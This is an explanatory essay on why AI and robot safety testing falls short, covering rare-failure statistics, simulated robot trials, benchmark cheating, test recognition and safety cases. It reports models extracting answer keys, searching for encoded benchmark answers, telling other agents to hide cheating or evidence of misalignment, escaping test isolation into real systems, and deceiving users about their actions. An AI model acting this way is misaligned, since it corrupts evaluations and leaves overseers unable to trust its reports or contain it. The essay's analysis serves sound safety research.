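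Testers can't list every condition a general model will face. A tester can reword "clear the table" in a hundred ways and still not think of the case where a baby is asleep in a basket among the plates. Conditions vary even more for coding agents, since each task brings its own files, tools, permissions and network.

Developers therefore learn about some failures only when people start using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which employees saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. This approach is sensible for reversible mistakes, but much less reassuring for a failure that does serious harm the first time.

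### How many trials are enough?

Rare failures need a surprisingly large number of trials, even when the tester knows the conditions. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

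(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table uses the exact formula, which matters when there are few trials.

| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each condition. Seven kinds of change at three strengths make 21 conditions, which need about 63,000 trials. If each trial takes five minutes, one robot would have to run nonstop for about seven months.

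Even *LIBERO-MOR*, a large benchmark by current standards, has only 200 attempts for each combination of disturbance and strength, or five for each of 40 tasks. Five successes in five attempts at a task would still be consistent with a failure rate of 45%. The 200 attempts are enough to reveal the large losses found on the benchmark, but not to show that a robot is safe.

The figure of 63,000 is also a low estimate. It gives 95% confidence for each condition separately, but to have 95% confidence in all 21 at once, a tester using a simple correction needs about 6,000 trials per condition, or 127,000 in total. Even without that correction, a single failure in a condition raises the number of trials needed there from 3,000 to about 4,700. Testing every pair of the seven changes, at every combination of strengths, adds 189 conditions and 567,000 trials.

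Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day would fail about seven times a year, which is acceptable if it drops a spoon but not if it burns someone.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn little about other kitchens from three thousand runs in the same kitchen. An attacker breaks the second assumption by searching for the worst conditions, as the adversaries did against KataGo. Testers therefore also need people or programs that look for failures.

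### Testing a robot inside generated video

Physical trials are slow, and some are too dangerous to run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's robot policies inside a video model. They fine-tuned Veo 2, which normally generates video from text, on recordings of robots. The resulting world model generates the views from the robot's four cameras, and the policy acts in it for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the task succeeded.

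The researchers compared the simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They measured how well it ranked policies with the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wrongᵢⱼ )

R is the real success rate, and wrongᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If there are only two policies, with real success rates of 80% and 74%, and the simulator ranks the worse one higher, the MMRV is 0.06. A perfect ranking has an MMRV of 0.

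In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The researchers then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and new objects to photographs of the scenes, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would affect success least and a new object to pick up would affect it most, with a new background in between. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86.

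That correlation is encouraging but imprecise. It compares types of change, so it apparently rests on only four or five points. With five points, a 95% confidence interval around 0.86 would reach to about zero.

A simulator's results can correlate well with real results and still give the wrong failure rate. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on the real robot, and the simulator predicts 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 30 points too low. Such a simulator can help a developer choose between policies, but 3,000 simulated trials without a failure would not show that the real robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

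The simulator may be more useful for finding hazards. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select scenes in which the safe action depended on both the image and the request. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props, and the real robot also behaved unsafely. The simulator can therefore find real hazards, but measuring how many it misses would require real trials of scenes where the video looked safe.

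The generated videos still contain obvious errors. In one, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. Choromanski and colleagues say contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and eight seconds is too short for most household jobs.

Less obvious errors are more worrying. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can conceal physical mistakes. They argue that a simulator provides better evidence the more independent it is of the policy and the better it covers the conditions in which the policy will be used. The familiar scenes in the Veo experiment resembled the training data of both the policy and the simulator, so the two could have the same gaps.

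### Models that cheat on the test

Coding agents sometimes look for a test's answer key, which can make their scores almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

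Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored its cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

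Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on four, solves three of the others and fails the remaining three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester leaves out the four attempts. Depending on the scoring, the model's estimated time horizon could therefore be shorter than these tasks, longer, or about the same.

None of the three ways of handling a cheat is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success mixes programming skill with skill at finding loopholes. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks in this case, even though that option seems neutral.

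METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence is reasonable but weaker, since models may cheat on other benchmarks too. Rogero cites a review by Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. Cursor used another model to audit the attempts, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

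Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. It cheated in 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Clear instructions worked much better on some models in *ImpossibleBench*, so their effect varies with the model and task.

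METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise the test

Some models work out that they are being tested, or even which test it is. According to Rogero, Anthropic saw this when it ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Sometimes the model stopped researching the question, inferred which benchmark it came from, and looked for the encoded answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

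This affects safety tests more than ability tests, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Agents in the Absent Supervisor grid could see whether a supervisor was present, but a language model has to infer this from clues, such as an invented company name, an overly neat dilemma or, as Højmark and colleagues found with GPT-5.5, a prompt that states what the grader wants.

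Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a share q of the tests, then:

measured failure rate = p · (1 − q)

If p is 1% and q is 90%, the failure rate in testing is 0.1%. More trials would make the estimate of that rate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in real use. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate in testing is probably below 0.1%, but the rate in real use could still be 1%.

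Recognizing a test can also bias the result the other way. A model may attack a company it has identified as fictional when it would refuse to attack a real one. To interpret either result, a tester needs to know whether the model identified the scenario as a test, and the model's written reasoning may not show this.

METR saw Sol reason a substantial amount about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that this behaviour was so visible. It reasons that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

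This argument makes test results hard to interpret, since a falling rate of misbehaviour could mean either that the model is safer or that its misbehaviour is better hidden. It is easier to tell which when developers avoid training on the model's written reasoning, and METR praises OpenAI for avoiding it. METR adds that an ordinary test before release can't settle the question, and that outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

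### Tests that cause harm

Testing whether a model can break into computers requires giving it something to attack. If the test environment's isolation fails, the model can attack real systems, as in the break-ins by Claude models and the attack on Hugging Face.

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that models had uploaded files to the internet to create citations and used websites and software repositories to exchange information. One unreleased model told an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide its cheating. Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that the company had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said this was not a security incident.

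OpenAI cautions that the six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. They also don't show how many cases went undetected. The company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders reported them.

The isolation around a test therefore needs testing too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It describes limiting each model's privileges, running the work on virtual machines and cutting whole computer clusters off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to reach the internet, escape or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they fail, the isolation may still be weak, because the models may not have tried their best or may not know of a weakness that a future model might find.

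Isolating an agent makes a test safer but also less realistic, and perhaps easier for the agent to recognise as a test. For example, an agent that will browse the web in use must practise on copies of websites, which may be out of date or obviously fake. Developers can reduce the problem by recording realistic responses from outside services, but they can't anticipate everything an agent might try.

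### Asking for a safety case

Since no single test is enough, some industries ask for an argument that brings the evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Reviewers can challenge each part of the argument. For a household robot, the developer might claim that the robot won't injure anyone in an ordinary home, then support this with trial results, a limit on the arm's force and evidence that the stop button works.

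On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending this idea to training, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's August delay of its largest run had already served a similar purpose, because the company used smaller runs in the meantime to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards.

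Moving the safety case from release to training makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because the agents did their damage before release. But it makes the case harder to write, because the developer has to show that a model is safe to train before its final abilities exist. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it may be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

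Its guidelines have three parts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary published the next day, lists their main items:

- Technical safeguards include reviewing training data and earlier runs, improving the graders, containing and monitoring the model, and not training on its written reasoning. Alignment tests should track whether the model games or recognises them.
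- Operational rules include written dissents that imagine how a run could go wrong, audits, and the ability to pause a run or restore an earlier version. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve.
- After an incident, the company should look for the root cause, ask how it could have detected the problem, and publish what it learned.

A list of good practices doesn't by itself show that a particular run is safe, because it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or what result would stop the run.

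Mowshowitz thinks the full version would be far better than current practice but not a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks and wants more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That would give developers more data, since attempts should be more common than successful escapes.

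Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI wrongly assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a laboratory should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz is less strict, and would accept some risk if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it. No number of trials without incidents can provide the guarantee Heelan wants, but cutting off the model's network access comes closer than training it to behave.

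Internal tests have stopped at least one release. In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

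In these reviews, companies still mostly judge their own work, and a careful company may fall behind a faster one. On 30 November, OpenAI therefore proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

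OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower perplexity. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve such reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, and OpenAI doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
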